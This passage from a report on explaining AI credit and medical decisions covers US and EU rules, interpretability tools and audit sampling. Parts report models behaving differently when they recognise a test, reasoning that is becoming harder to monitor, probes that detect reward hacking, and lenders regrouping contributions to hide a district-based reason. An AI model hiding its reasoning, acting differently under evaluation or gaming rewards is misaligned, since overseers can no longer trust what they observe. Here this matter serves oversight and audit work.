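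The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025. In CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), Acting Director Russell Vought explained that the bureau would issue guidance only where that guidance was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" while the bureau reviews the documents. During the review, the bureau will not rely on them or prioritize enforcement against firms that depart from them.

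Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit despite the withdrawal. Most of the 2022 circular restated rules that are still in force, and a court could reach the same conclusion about black-box models without it. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, advises lawyers how to keep using the withdrawn documents in litigation. But lenders have lost a clear official statement about complex models, and they have less reason to fear that the bureau will act.

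The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July. None concerns refusal notices, but one affects the use of a concept inventory by removing the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally.

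A lender that finds a concept close to "lives in a poor district" therefore faces less legal risk under this federal rule than before, but it may still be liable under state law. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that many states still recognise claims based on disproportionate effects. In 2025, Massachusetts announced a settlement with a student lender over fair-lending violations that stemmed partly from its AI models.

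In November 2026 the Federal Reserve was still warning that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A list of input columns would show that a network uses rent records, but a concept inventory might also show whether it combines them into something that closely tracks where people live.

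Colorado will require more disclosure than federal law does. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. The state's implementing rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

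Colorado's approach suits an applicant who wants to find a wrong entry, but a model may use hundreds of entries. The bank could group them by concept and list the concepts that lowered the score most first. An applicant refused partly for "recent missed payments" would then find the relevant entries first.

### When three inputs describe one thing

Even a faithful explanation can produce different reasons depending on how the lender groups its inputs. Suppose a bank's network refuses an applicant, and an explanation method gives these invented contributions to her score:

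| Input | Contribution | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Credit applications in the past six months | −0.40 | Recent applications |
| Share of her total card limit in use | −0.25 | Credit use |
| Share of the limit in use on her fullest card | −0.25 | Credit use |
| Number of cards close to their limit | −0.25 | Credit use |

If the bank ranks the inputs, the main reason for refusal is that she applied for credit too often. If it adds up the contributions for each concept, the main reason is that she uses too much of her available credit:

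credit use = −0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.75

recent applications = −0.40

The first answer could lead her to wait six months before reapplying, without paying down her cards. The second is better advice, provided the three columns measure much the same thing.

The ranking by inputs depends partly on how many columns the bank bought. If it had bought only one measure of card use, that column might have received most of the −0.75 and ranked first. In that case, the applicant would receive a different main reason, even though her behaviour and the bank's view of it could be the same.

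Grouping also affects which reasons fit in the letter. Suppose a short time in her current job contributed another −0.20, and the bank lists four reasons. If the bank ranks inputs, three of the four reasons are about card use, and her short time in the job is left out. If it ranks concepts, the letter lists credit use, recent applications and time in the job, and has room for one more reason.

The bank can check the grouping by setting all three card-use columns to typical values and seeing whether the score rises by roughly 0.75. Changing one column at a time may be misleading, because the other two still give the network much of the same information. Changing only the total share in use also creates an applicant who could hardly exist, with low overall use and several cards near their limit.

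### Who decides the grouping

The provisions that the CFPB quoted contain no rule for grouping correlated inputs, so in practice the lender or its supplier decides. A concept inventory makes the choice somewhat less arbitrary. If one unit in the network combines all three columns, the bank has evidence that the model treats them as one thing. People still have to name the unit and decide how strong a column's connection must be to count as part of the concept.

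The name must also be specific enough to meet the legal standard. "High use of available credit" describes the three columns fairly well. "Financial profile" would also describe them, but it covers nearly everything else the bank knows about the applicant and gives the applicant nothing to act on.

A lender could abuse this freedom by combining good and bad contributions. Suppose the applicant also has several old accounts, which add 0.60 to her score. If the lender groups these with card use under "account management", the total is only −0.15. Recent applications then become the main reason again, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

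Splitting a reason across several columns can hide it equally well. A bank that would rather not give "the area where you live" as a reason might have five columns about the applicant's district, each contributing −0.15. Together they contribute −0.75, but each would rank below a −0.25 for card use. The bank could then send an apparently accurate list of reasons that leaves out the district.

The bank can make such abuse harder by choosing its groups before it sees any refusals and using the same groups for every applicant. It should also keep the ungrouped contributions, so that an examiner can try another grouping and see how often the main reason changes. The choice of groups hardly matters if the main reason changes in 3% of refusals, but the bank needs a very good argument for its choice if the figure is 40%.

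Lenders have similar discretion over the comparison group. A contribution of −0.40 means that the applicant did worse than whichever group the lender chose. Regulation B's official interpretations allow a comparison with all applicants, or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. If the average applicant made one recent credit application, and those who barely passed made three, an applicant with three does worse than the first group but the same as the second.

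### Models with built-in constraints

A lender can avoid some of these problems by limiting what its model may learn. A common limit is a monotonic constraint, which fixes the direction of an input's effect. For missed payments, the developer would require that

f(x with more missed payments) ≤ f(x)

for every application x, where f is the score. The network can still decide how much a missed payment matters, and let that depend on other inputs, but an extra missed payment can never help.

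Such a constraint makes a counterfactual much more reliable. If the score can never fall as debt falls, an applicant who is told that 15% less debt would mean approval can conclude that 16% less would too, without knowing anything else about the network. This holds as long as the rest of the application and the model stay the same.

An additive model goes further by scoring each input separately and adding up the results:

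f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each input's contribution to the score is then exact because it is part of the calculation, not an estimate made afterwards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues count these models as inherently interpretable. The effect of card use would still be split among the three card-use columns, so the lender would still have to group them.

A credit model can also have the groups built in. Rudin and colleagues designed one for a 2018 competition run by FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score. They sorted the 23 inputs into ten subscales, such as delinquency and credit inquiries, scored each subscale, and combined the scores into an estimate of risk. They reported that the model was as accurate as other neural networks on FICO's data. The design is very close to a concept bottleneck model, except that the concepts come from existing columns, so nobody has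 to label thousands of examples.

The competition used a single set of home-equity credit applications, so the result doesn't prove that every lender could do without a black box. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 working paper in which Alonso-Robisco and others also try to improve both default prediction and interpretability by constraining a model's internal logic during training. Its subtitle, "who wins, and who loses", is a reminder that a constraint can change which applicants get credit even if overall accuracy stays the same.

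Monotonic constraints can't make a model fair. A network with them on every column could still rely, in a consistent direction, on a concept close to "lives in a poor district". Some effects also have no single correct direction. Someone who never uses her credit cards may give a lender less evidence of reliability than someone who uses them a little, so forcing the score to fall as card use rises could make the model less accurate.

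Many lenders still explain their models after building them. Among the British firms in the 2024 survey, the most widely used methods were SHAP and feature importance, which ranks inputs by their influence on a model. FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and Stanford researchers tested tools from seven companies on credit models. They found that some tools reliably identified inputs that drove a refusal, but no tool did best on every test. A bank therefore can't assume that a tool that worked on another lender's model will work on its own.

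The bank can run a similar test on its own refusals. Suppose it takes 1,000 refused applications and changes the inputs behind the stated reasons to values typical of approved applicants. If 600 of the applications then pass, compared with 100 when it changes an equal number of randomly chosen inputs, the stated reasons appear to have strongly influenced the refusals. The bank should test grouped and ungrouped reasons separately, changing the same number of inputs each time. Otherwise the grouped reasons would have an unfair advantage because they cover more inputs.

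## What can be asked of large language models

A bank might use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read the letters people send with their loan applications and recommend approval or refusal. The US model risk guidance excludes generative AI, but the bank's own validators, or an assessor elsewhere, would still want to know which concepts the model relies on. This would be much harder to find out for a large language model than for a skin classifier.

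### Why the image method does not carry over

The most obvious obstacle is the size of the models. Dreyer and colleagues described the skin classifier with 512 units, so an assessor spending a minute on each could check every label in just over a working day. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) splits part of one of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, into 131,000 features. Checking their labels at the same pace would take about 2,200 hours.

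As in image networks, a single neuron may serve several functions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that the connections can mislead too, because two features that never occur together in real text may still be strongly linked.

Then there is the output. A relevance map divides up one number, such as a melanoma score, but a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A 300-word recommendation would need hundreds of maps, and the reason for refusing the loan may not sit in any one word. The bank can get around this by making the model answer only "approve" or "refuse" and using the probabilities of the two words as a score:

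score = log p(approve) − log p(refuse)

This gives the map a single number to start from. But if the model writes several paragraphs of reasoning before it answers, the map may trace the answer mostly to those paragraphs and show little about the applicant's letter.

Many suppliers keep their models' weights secret. A bank that sends letters to such a model over the internet gets only text back, so it cannot build an inventory or a relevance map.

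### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is the best-known tool for turning a language model's activity into something like a concept inventory. The analyst first runs a large amount of text through the model and records the activations, the lists of numbers that a layer produces at each token. A second, much smaller network then learns to rebuild each activation from a few features. If x is the activation, f the list of feature strengths and x̂ the rebuilt activation, then:

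f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The autoencoder learns the weights W and the constants b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is usually far longer than x, but most of its entries should be zero. A common way to achieve this is to train the autoencoder to minimise:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. Another version, TopK, keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

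The penalty λ affects which concepts appear. In an invented example, the activation for one letter is (4, 4). A "late payment" feature with a strength of 5 rebuilds it as (3, 4), and adding an "apology" feature with a strength of 0.9 gives (3.9, 4). With λ at 0.1, L is 1.5 for "late payment" alone and 0.6 for both features, so "apology" is kept because it lowers L. With λ at 2, L is 11 for "late payment" alone and 11.81 for both, so "apology" is dropped. Because the features can change while the language model stays the same, a supplier who files features should also file the value of λ.

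The last step is labelling. The analyst collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and another language model writes a description of what they share. Paulo and Belrose tested such descriptions on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not, and the average score was 0.72 out of 1.

### What the features leave out

Rebuilt activations are imperfect copies. In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported that when GPT-4 ran on activations rebuilt from 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% as much computing power. The artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, described earlier, showed that autoencoders can rebuild most of the activity and still miss most of the true features.

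A small reconstruction error would not be enough to show that an explanation captures the model's behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares two ways of training an edit to a model's activations so that the model behaves as if its prompt had been different. Training the edit to match the model's outputs reproduced the behaviour better than training it to match the model's activations.

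The features also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting values. For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one run had a close counterpart in the other, which is about 0.18 on the stability measure from the section on testing. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% matched. Even after nine runs, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others.

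Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The nearest feature in the other run responded to characters embedded in longer words. A supplier who trained only the second autoencoder would have filed an inventory without the citation feature and had no way of knowing it was missing. Autoencoders trained with the penalty in the formula above were more stable than the TopK kind, but Paulo and Belrose conclude that neither kind's features should be treated as an exhaustive list of what a model uses.

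Probes are simpler than sparse autoencoders and often work better for detecting a named concept. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one thing, much like the concept activation vectors that can test an image network for rulers. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says that Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks in 2025 and gave research on them a lower priority. On one of those tasks, detecting harmful requests, ordinary probes did better than probes restricted to autoencoder features, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of request.

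Researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, think the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives a preliminary estimate that about 90% of the neurons in one language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. A written description of a neuron was enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage.

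That last figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test. A description such as "legal language" would separate contracts from random web pages even if the neuron responded only to arbitration clauses. Tigges and colleagues got a more impressive result from a stricter test. They switched a neuron off, replaced its strong activity with what the description predicted, and recovered 73% of the repairable damage. If these results hold up, a supplier might skip the autoencoder and describe the neurons behind one task. An assessor would still want a random baseline, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that many methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

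### Translating activations into text

A newer approach replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original.

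Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses these translations when it audits a model before release. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations revealed cases where the model's activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although it never mentioned a test in its output.

Concept-level explanations can also reveal what a model has inferred about a person. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran English essays by writers with nine different native languages through Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For almost every wording of the question, the model identified the writer's native language more accurately from translations of its activations than from the essay. A bank's validators would want to know whether a model makes the same inference from loan letters, because native language is a close proxy for national origin.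 But they could not learn from the translation whether the inference affected the model's recommendation.

Translations often contain false details, partly because of the training method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can identify the right activation and still describe it wrongly. If "an angry letter from a landlord" leads the second model to the right numbers, training rewards the description even if the letter came from a tenant.

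*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false claims does not fall with more training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increase even as the translations become more useful for predicting behaviour. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't. So a validator might accept that a model was representing "late payments" but should not trust "two missed payments in March".

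Some repairs improve the translations. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, although a longer phase made the translations vague. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) turn the activation back into source text and then use a separate model to question that text. Their method recovered up to 9.3 percentage points more of the details than the best rival method. However, translating every token of a long document is too expensive.

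The most sobering result for a regulator is that three interpretability tools did not help AI agents predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). *Would this change your answer?* gave each agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt. Some agents could also consult sparse autoencoder features, activation translations or a tool that answers questions about activations. The translations usually mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but they linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

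All three tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide a particular quirk. They may therefore be better at finding something odd than at explaining an ordinary decision, which is what a refused applicant needs.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components. This has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Nanda and Smith (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A regulator who demanded a complete account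 of a model would be asking banks and hospitals for something that two of the best-equipped teams in the field no longer treat as their main goal.

### Why written reasoning is not a relevance map

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a refused applicant would find this far easier to read than a list of features. But the model generates this reasoning word by word, as it generates the answer, and may leave out something that decided the result. A relevance map, by contrast, is calculated from the network's activity.

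A bank can test a model's stated reason for refusing credit by editing the application. In an invented example, the model refuses an applicant in 27 of 30 runs and gives two missed payments as the reason. The bank deletes the missed payments, and the model still refuses in 25 runs. The bank then restores them and changes only the address, to one in a richer district, and refusals fall to 6. If the bank copied the model's stated reason into its refusal letter, it would be giving the applicant a false reason, which US credit law does not allow.

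Karvonen and colleagues found that one model misstated what a short piece of computer code did in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. They also found models whose written reasoning did not reveal what had driven their behaviour.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Assessors can still use written reasoning to get ideas about what to test.

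### The EU code of practice

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models. Their technical documentation must cover "the relevance of the different parameters", but only "as applicable". Annex IV uses the same puzzling phrase without that qualifier.

Providers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It does not require a concept inventory or relevance maps. The form in its transparency chapter covers details such as the model's architecture, training data and energy use. The safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, calls for state-of-the-art evaluations. Most of its examples test behaviour through methods such as benchmarks and attempts to provoke harmful output.

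The code puts more emphasis on written reasoning. It lists "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" among its examples of emerging safety measures, and says outside evaluators should be able to see a model's reasoning where it exists. A provider could therefore follow the whole code without examining the model's activations.

A bank that builds a creditworthiness system on someone else's language model becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to document that system's logic. The model's supplier must give the bank enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but does not have to share the weights.

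### Demands that a supplier or a bank could meet

The bank can test a good deal using inputs and outputs alone. A regulator could name a task, such as recommending approval or refusal, and a concept that should not affect it, such as the applicant's native language. The bank would then prepare several hundred letters in two versions that differ only in signs of native language, and count how often the recommendation changes. It would also need to run identical letters twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the recommendation changes in 9% of the altered pairs and 4% of the identical ones, native language probably affects it. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1–2 investigating one behaviour with 5 to 15 such experiments.

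If the supplier cooperates, a regulator could also ask how reliably a monitor detects a specific behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of figure a regulator could use, although its monitor is the model's own written assessment of a conversation, not a probe. That monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

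A monitor's detection rate and false-positive rate both matter, and so does the frequency of the behaviour. If 1,000 in a million conversations are harmful, a monitor that detects 78% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the conversations it flags are harmful. The 78% is a share of the harmful conversations another classifier found, so the true detection rate could be lower if that classifier missed some.

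| Demand | Access needed | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| How often a named change to the input alters the output of a named task | Inputs and outputs | Yes |
| Detection and false-positive rates for one named concept or behaviour | Activations, if the monitor is a probe | Yes, given enough labelled examples |
| A relevance map for a fixed "approve" or "refuse" answer | Weights | Experimental, and only with ablations |
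| A translation of activations into text | Weights | As a lead to investigate, not as proof |
| A full concept inventory | Weights | No |

A supplier could label each of several million features and call the result a full inventory, but no assessor could read it all, and a second training run might replace most of the entries.

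## How outside assessors check an explanation, and how a misleading one can pass

An assessor could read all 512 entries in the skin classifier's concept inventory in a couple of days, but she could not tell from reading them whether they are true. To find out, she has to test the explanation on the model, and the tests she can run depend on what the provider lets her use.

### From the claim to the finding

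Suppose the provider claims in its file that the classifier recognises melanoma mainly by blue-white veils, irregular streaks and ragged borders, and that rulers in the photographs hardly affect it. The assessor first turns this into statements that a test could refute. "Mainly" might mean that the three concepts together receive at least 60% of the relevance, and "hardly" that adding a ruler changes the diagnosis in fewer than 5% of photographs. If the provider won't commit to figures, she can record that the claim is too vague to check and send the file back.

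Next, she must get access and check that she has the right network. The provider may have retrained the classifier after making the inventory, perhaps without realising that this matters. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the provider recorded the network's hash when it made the inventory, she can recalculate it and compare. If she can't see the file, she can at least send the same photographs to the test system and to the product on sale, and check that the scores agree.

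She then draws the cases at random from photographs that the provider did not use to build the inventory. If the provider picks the cases, she learns little about the photographs it left out, even from a perfect result.

The assessor then reruns the explanation with the provider's code and settings. If the maps match, the provider reported its calculation accurately, but a flawed method can produce the same wrong map every time. So she also compares each map with an ablation and a random control. In the invented ruler example from the section on testing, a rerun would have reproduced the map exactly without revealing that it disagreed with the ablation.

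The last step is to record the finding in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. An entry that says only "Explanation verified" is nearly useless to a hospital. A better entry would name the version of the network and continue: "In 59 random photographs from two hospitals, switching off the leading concept always lowered the score by more than switching off random units. None of the photographs showed a plaster." A reader can then see that the test leaves open whether the result holds for photographs with a plaster.

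### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the assessor can check | What she still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the claims are specific, the figures agree with each other and the provider ran controls | Whether the figures are true |
| Queries (sending inputs and receiving outputs) | Whether rulers, plasters and harmless changes affect the diagnosis | Which units respond to them, and how much the inventory covers |
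| Model weights | Ablation, coverage, the randomised control and a second inventory | Why the network learned a spurious concept |
| Training data | How often each artefact appears beside each diagnosis | Whether the network learned to use it |

An assessor can find many problems by reading the documents carefully. If the relevance scores don't add up to the output, the calculation may contain a mistake or be missing a part. The assessor can also check whether the provider set its label threshold before or after seeing the results.

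The assessor can use queries to test whether a plaster makes the skin classifier miss melanomas, which may be the most urgent question about it. She can paste a plaster onto clean photographs of melanomas and count how many diagnoses change to "not melanoma", without knowing which unit responds to plasters. She can't use queries to confirm that the provider has labelled the units correctly.

With the training data, the assessor could see what to test for. If plasters appear in hundreds of photographs of harmless lesions and in none of melanomas, the network could have learned to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless, and she should test for plasters even if the inventory doesn't list them.

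To protect its trade secrets, a provider could keep its weights and run the assessor's ablations on its own computers while she watches. She then has to be sure that the provider is running the same network as in the product on sale. She could include photographs that she has already put through that product and check that the scores match.

### When a notified body can reach the trained model

The AI Act gives notified bodies access in a fixed order, with the trained model last. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the body first examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, through remote tools if necessary. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory.

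The body can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, when access is necessary to assess conformity and "all other reasonable means" have proved insufficient. Intellectual property and trade secret laws still apply.

This order protects providers, but it makes concept-level explanations harder to check, because running ablations, measuring coverage and building a second inventory all require the weights. The body can partly get around this by choosing the photographs and requiring the provider to run the ablations. If the results contradict the file, or the provider can't explain them, the body has good evidence to support a reasoned request. Nobody yet knows how much testing a body must do before it has exhausted the "other reasonable means".

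These powers cover the skin classifier. A device maker follows the assessment procedure in the medical device rules, but under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the Act's provisions on data, further tests and access to the model apply within that procedure. The same is true of the rule that a provider whose training data fall short of the Act's requirements must retrain the system before applying for another assessment. A notified body that found plasters only beside harmless lesions in the training data could argue that the data fall short.

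After approving the system, the body carries out periodic audits and may run additional tests during them, so it could repeat the plaster test on an updated network.

The bank's credit model does not go through this outside assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps which systems need one. Among the high-risk uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require a notified body. Providers of all the others, including credit models, assess their own systems. An outside authority may investigate later, and for a bank this is generally the financial supervisor.

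Jacobs and colleagues point out that most custom-made medical devices also need no outside assessment under the device rules, so the AI Act does not treat AI in them as high-risk. Their example is custom-made software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions that could cause death if wrong.

### How many cases to draw

An assessor can't rerun every explanation a system will ever produce, so she needs to know how much a sample can prove. Suppose a case counts as a failure if switching off the map's leading concept lowers the score by no more than switching off random units. If the map fails in a share p of all cases, the chance of drawing n random cases without a failure is:

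(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, she needs a sample that a map with a 5% failure rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

Fifty-nine cases without a failure are enough. To support a failure rate below 1%, the assessor needs 299 cases without a failure. If she is willing to accept one failure, she needs more cases.

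| Limit on the failure rate | Cases needed if none may fail | Cases needed if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A good provider can easily fail the test with the smaller sample. A map that fails in only 1% of cases is well within the 5% limit, but it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 cases. With 93 cases and one permitted failure, the chance of rejecting it drops to 24%. The assessor has to choose between the two designs before she starts, because accepting one failure after seeing it would weaken the test.

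The assessor also has to count every attempt the provider makes. If the true failure rate is 5% and the provider may submit ten fresh samples of 59, it has about a 39% chance of getting at least one sample with no failures. A provider that fails should have to change something, or explain the failure, before it tries again.

A random sample can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose the map is wrong whenever a photograph shows a plaster, and plasters appear in 1% of photographs. A random sample of 59 photographs has a 55% chance of containing no plasters. The assessor should also draw a second sample of 59 in which every photograph shows a plaster, and report the two results separately. She should use only one photograph per patient, because pictures of the same mole tend to pass or fail together.

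The same reasoning applies to labels. If 26 of the inventory's 512 labels (about 5%) are wrong, a random draw of 55 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. The draw can be slightly smaller than 59 because the list is finite. But a random draw is as likely to pick a unit that hardly affects any diagnosis as one that affects thousands, so the assessor should also check the units that affect the most diagnoses.

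At 15 minutes per case, 59 cases would take about 15 hours and 299 nearly two working weeks. Software could run most of the comparisons much faster and leave the doubtful ones to a person.

### What assessors ask for today

European assessors of medical devices mostly examine how a manufacturer works. Their shared questionnaire, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), is non-mandatory guidance on good practice from Team-NB and IG-NB, the European and German associations of notified bodies. Its stated approach is to place requirements on processes rather than products, because the associations believe that only good processes throughout a product's life can make AI devices safe.

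One question is whether the manufacturer evaluates "to what extent the results achieved are based on causal relationships (explainable AI)". A manufacturer could take "causal relationships" to mean what caused the model's output or what is causally connected to the disease. An ablation can show that the "ruler" unit helped cause the diagnosis, but a ruler has no causal connection with cancer. A relevance map is therefore evidence about what caused the output, and someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether the concept has anything to do with the disease. The question is also about whether an evaluation was done, so a manufacturer could answer "yes" even if a careful evaluation gave bad results.

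Other questions would help an assessor find spurious concepts. Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer has discussed what could bias its validation and test data, and whether it has examined the data on which the model did particularly well or badly. Photographs with plasters could turn up among the model's best or worst results. The associations also ask about the risk that users misunderstand an explanation. The questionnaire does not yet cover the AI Act's specific requirements, which the associations plan to add in a revision.

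An assessor can examine a company's procedures without a specialist in neural networks, and good procedures should also help with the next version of the product. But a company can follow a sensible procedure and still produce a false inventory, which the assessor would notice only if she reran part of the procedure.

In *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the association of TÜV technical inspection companies and Fraunhofer HHI proposed a "certification readiness matrix". This table records how ready different aspects of an AI system are for an audit at each stage of the system's life. It is a sensible way to avoid demanding checks that auditors cannot carry out yet. Fraunhofer HHI also developed SemanticLens, so it has an interest in how regulators view such tools.

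A planned European standard, prEN 18285, could make assessments more consistent. According to VDE, a German technology association, it will set out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence required for each part of the AI Act.

If a bank built its credit model itself, its validators can usually work with the weights, the training data and the developers, and they can repeat a test every month. A notified body would get the same access only after exhausting its other options. But the validators work for the company that wants to use the model, so US guidance stresses their independence and their authority to demand changes, as the section on banks described. A supervisor could test that independence by picking 59 refused applications and watching the validators rerun the explanations.

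### Who would do the work

The AI Act probably still has no notified bodies, the outside assessors who would audit against it. No member state had appointed one as of November 2025, according to *Radiology AI Faces EU AI Act Compliance Hurdles*, a trade publication's summary of a journal article. After the EU institutions agreed on the 2026 amendment, Team-NB expected appointments to start in early 2027 at the earliest, because the EU and its member states first had to adopt further rules.

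Existing assessors of medical devices can fill some of the gap. A survey by GÖG (2026), Austria's public health institute, covered all 53 bodies designated under the EU's device rules. The amended AI Act lets these bodies assess AI devices if an authority has already checked that they meet certain requirements on independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to devices.

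That application may involve a lot of duplicated work. The amendment allows a single application for both laws only where the product law provides for one. BSI, a British certification company, points out that the Medical Device Regulation does not provide for one.

These bodies have also been losing staff. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that in 2025 the number of in-house device assessors fell by 8% and the number of subcontractors by 21%. The survey does not show how many of the remaining staff could run an ablation. Designation under the AI Act won't show this either, because its codes distinguish systems that process images from those that process text or structured data, but none refers to explanation methods.

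The association Team-NB told the European Commission in its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025) that incomplete files cause extra rounds of review and that keeping specialists qualified is expensive. It asked for clear rules on charging for the additional work, so it had a financial reason to stress the problem. It also questioned how detailed the qualification requirements for staff need to be. Looser requirements would make hiring easier but could leave a notified body with nobody able to challenge a concept inventory.

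Public authorities have limited resources too. According to the Future of Life Institute, only nine member states had designated both authorities the Act requires by 17 June 2026. Germany's federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), took on market surveillance on 29 July. The Bundestag bill behind this change estimated the agency's direct staff costs for the work at about €3.7 million a year. At an assumed €90,000 per person, that would pay for around 40 people.

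The European Commission handles enforcement for large language models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before it gained the power to demand access to the most capable models.

A regulator who expects every assessor to rebuild an inventory from scratch would therefore create a backlog of assessments. An assessor with two days could still rerun 59 maps or paste plasters onto a few hundred photographs.

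### The case against explanation as compliance

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify individual decisions about patients, partly because a doctor who sees a heat map still has to guess what the network found in the highlighted area. They recommend putting the effort into thorough validation of the model's performance instead. Doctors already rely on this kind of evidence when they prescribe drugs that trials show to work but whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

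The trials described earlier largely support these critics on explanations for clinicians. But validation can miss a model's reliance on a pattern that appears in both the training and test data, such as the skin classifier's reliance on plasters. The concept inventory gave the researchers a reason to test for that reliance. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find problems in a model. Their argument is therefore much stronger against showing a map to a dermatologist than against giving an inventory to an assessor.

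Bordt, Finck and colleagues conclude in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that after-the-fact explanations cannot achieve what the law wants from them when the provider's interests conflict with the recipient's. This is usually the case when a bank explains a refusal to an applicant. Explanation methods often disagree, so the bank can choose among them, and the applicant cannot prove that it chose badly. A provider can also make an explanation look acceptable without describing what the model relies on.

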